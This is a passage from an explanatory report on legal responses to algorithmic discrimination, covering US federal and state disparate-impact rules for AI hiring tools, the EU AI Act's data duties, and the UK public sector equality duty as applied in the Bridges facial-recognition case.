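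*Callais* makes a ruling on whether disparate-impact law is constitutional look closer, but remedies in voting and employment differ. To remedy a violation of the Voting Rights Act, a state may have to consider voters' race when drawing districts. An employer can usually remove a disparity by changing a test or an input for everyone, without classifying any applicant by race. A court that gives weight to this difference could uphold disparate-impact law in employment and still strike down an employer's use of separate thresholds by race.

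As Kim and Johnson stress, the Office's opinions have no special authority outside the executive branch. They guide the EEOC and the Justice Department, but judges may ignore them.

### The EEOC after the opinion

Other agencies acted on the opinion within weeks. On 31 July, the Office of Personnel Management, which regulates federal hiring, deleted references to the 1978 selection guidelines from its rules. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* notes that federal agencies must still use job-related selection procedures and that the direct effect on private employers is limited.

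In October the EEOC rescinded its 2012 guidance on arrest and conviction records. *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (Colvin, 2026) describes the guidance as best practices for screening applicants with a criminal history. Employers that buy automated background checks now have less federal advice on how to avoid a disparate impact, but the same statute still applies to them.

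On 8 December the commission voted 2–1 to stop requiring large companies to report their workers' race, ethnicity and sex each year. Companies had filed these reports since 1966 (NPR, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*, 2026). Lucas argued that the reports encourage employers to discriminate against people they do not regard as minorities, and that investigators can still subpoena the data. Kalpana Kotagal, the commission's only Democrat, replied that ending the reports would make discrimination "harder to prove".

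The reports covered employees and not rejected applicants, so they were never enough to prove a case against a hiring model, but they helped investigators decide which employers to examine. A subpoena is a poor substitute for the reports at that stage, because the agency needs some reason to open an investigation before it can ask for the data.

The status of the four-fifths rule is less clear. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC had asked the White House to review a proposal to withdraw the selection guidelines. *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*, on the British website TrustList, says that the commission voted to rescind them on 8 December. NPR's account of that day's vote does not mention this, so the report remains unconfirmed. Courts could still use an impact ratio as evidence even if no guideline recommended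 it.

A rejected applicant can still bring a disparate impact claim under Title VII. She must first file a complaint with the EEOC, but she can sue after the agency closes it, even if nobody investigated. Without an investigation, she loses the agency's power to demand the employer's data at public expense. This loss matters more when she challenges a model than when she challenges a diploma requirement, whose effect she could estimate from census figures.

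### How states and cities define algorithmic discrimination

State legislatures have gone in different directions, and some of their laws mention AI explicitly.

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 defined algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavours people because of a protected trait. The Act required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent it. The definition excluded testing a system for bias and using a system to widen an applicant pool. Because the treatment or impact had to be "unlawful", a gap in outcomes did not meet the definition by itself. In 2025 the legislature debated a replacement and postponed the Act to 30 June 2026, so companies should check the current text before relying on the original definition.

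An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It prohibits employers from using AI in recruitment and other employment decisions if it "has the effect of subjecting employees to discrimination", and requires them to tell people when they use AI for these decisions. The amendment also forbids using ZIP codes "as a proxy for protected classes". It is unclear whether this applies only when the employer intends them as a proxy. An employer that includes ZIP codes to estimate commuting time could argue that it is not using them as a proxy, even if the model learns to infer race from them.

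California's employment regulations on automated decisions took effect on 1 October 2025. They forbid both intentional discrimination and unjustified effects, and define a proxy as a characteristic "closely correlated" with a protected trait. This is close to the broad definition many computer scientists use, so separating lawful inputs from unlawful ones depends largely on the employer's defences. A court may consider whether the employer tested for bias, how recent and thorough the tests were, and what the employer did about the results. Employers must keep the relevant data for four years, which should help claimants.

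New Jersey adopted general disparate impact rules in December 2025. They apply to employment, housing, credit and other fields, and include decisions made by automated tools. Unlike the Illinois amendment, they also cover models used by lenders and landlords.

Texas's AI law, in force since 1 January 2026, forbids developing or deploying a system "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate". Under the law, a disparate impact does not by itself prove intent. Only the state attorney general can enforce it, and a company has 60 days to correct a violation. But the AI law did not repeal the disparate impact provision in the Texas Labor Code, so a Texas employer can comply with the AI law and still lose a claim over the effects of its hiring model.

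Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit each year and publish the results. The audit must give impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined, so it could reveal a disparity affecting only Black women. This law lets employers keep using a tool no matter how low its ratios are.

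The calculation can also hide a disparity at the top of a ranking. If a tool gives scores instead of recommendations, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women score above the median. The published ratio is 40/60, or 0.67. If the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, 18 men and 2 women, the ratio that matters to applicants is the ratio of interview rates, which is 2/18, or 0.11.

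Enforcement has also been weak. The city's consumer protection agency reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that its auditors had found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

The earlier hiring example shows how much the definition matters. The model recommends 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, and the employer does not know that it was trained on prejudiced scores.

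| Law | Consequence for the employer |
|---|---|
| Colorado, 2024 text | A violation only if the impact is unlawful and the employer failed to take reasonable care |
| Illinois AI amendment | A possible violation because of the effect, without proof of intent |
| California regulations | A possible violation unless the employer justifies the model; its testing record counts as evidence |
| New Jersey rules | A possible violation unless the employer justifies the model |
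| Texas AI law | No violation, because the employer did not intend to discriminate |
| New York City Local Law 144 | A duty to publish the ratio of 0.60 |

The federal government has begun to oppose some of these laws. Executive Order 14281 directed the attorney general to consider whether federal law overrides state rules on disparate impact. A December 2025 order included criticism of Colorado's Act by name and created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Neither order can repeal a state law. Overturning one would take an act of Congress, a successful lawsuit or a decision by the state itself.

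### Data duties in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act leaves the definitions of direct and indirect discrimination to existing equality law. It mainly adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including those that screen job applicants, assess consumers' creditworthiness, set prices for life and health insurance, or decide on public benefits.

Article 10 of the Act governs the data that providers, the organisations that develop these systems, use for training and testing. Several of its requirements match sources of bias described earlier:

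- Providers must state their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". A hospital supplier would have to explain why spending is a suitable measure of need.
- The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. This addresses under-representation and faulty inputs.
- Providers must look for biases that could lead to discrimination forbidden by EU law, and take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce them.
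- The data must reflect the place and setting in which people will use the system, so a lender could not simply assume that foreign loan records fit its own customers.

Another article requires providers to reduce the risk of feedback loops in systems that keep learning after release. Organisations that use a system must make sure that any input data they control are relevant and representative.

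These duties do not guarantee equal outcomes. The Act sets no minimum impact ratio, and a dataset can be accurate and representative of an unequal society. A provider that finds unequal outcomes has to judge whether they could amount to indirect discrimination. That depends on whether they can be justified, and the customer may have to provide the justification. For most of these systems, including those for hiring and credit, the provider also checks its own compliance.

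The 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed fields such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. The separate permission to use sensitive data to detect bias is already in force.

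A company that breaks the data rules will face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (with lower limits for small firms). Breaking the rules will not by itself prove discrimination, and complying with them will not be a defence to a discrimination claim, but the records that providers must keep could help a claimant. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights can ask for documentation of a high-risk system, including what the provider knew about its performance for different groups.

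### The British duty to look for bias

Since 2011, section 149 of the Equality Act 2010 has required British public authorities to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity whenever they exercise their functions. The duty concerns how an authority considers equality before making a decision, so an authority can breach it even if nobody proves direct or indirect discrimination.

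The Court of Appeal applied the public sector equality duty to facial recognition in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). The police had used cameras in public places to compare passers-by with a watchlist. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged the practice after the police used the cameras near him while he was shopping and again at a protest.

The court held that the police had breached the equality duty by never taking reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. There was no clear evidence that it was. The manufacturer had refused, for commercial reasons, to disclose details of its training data. The court found this understandable but held that the police could not delegate their duty to a supplier.

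The police said that, as a safeguard, an officer would look at each match before anyone approached the person. The court did not accept this as a substitute for checking the software, partly because people also make mistakes when they identify faces.

A police witness had also reviewed the system's alerts and seen no sign of bias. But the software deleted the data of everyone it did not match, so he did not know the race or sex of all the people scanned and could not calculate each group's false alert rate. Suppose the system wrongly flagged 10 Black people and 40 white people. If it had scanned 1,000 Black people and 9,000 white people, the false alert rates would be 1% and 0.44%. If it had scanned equal numbers of each, the white rate would be four times the Black rate.

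Under *Bridges*, people can challenge a public body's model when they cannot obtain the evidence for a discrimination claim. They can ask what the body did to check for bias, and a court can rule against it if it did nothing. The remedy is limited because a body that investigates properly may still decide to use an imperfect system. The court found two other legal faults with the police's use of the cameras, including too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to deploy the cameras, but it did not ban the technology.

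The duty also covers private companies when they carry out public functions, such as running a prison. It does not cover ordinary employers or banks. They can buy a model without asking how it performs for different groups, and they will have to defend its use under equality law only if somebody brings a claim.
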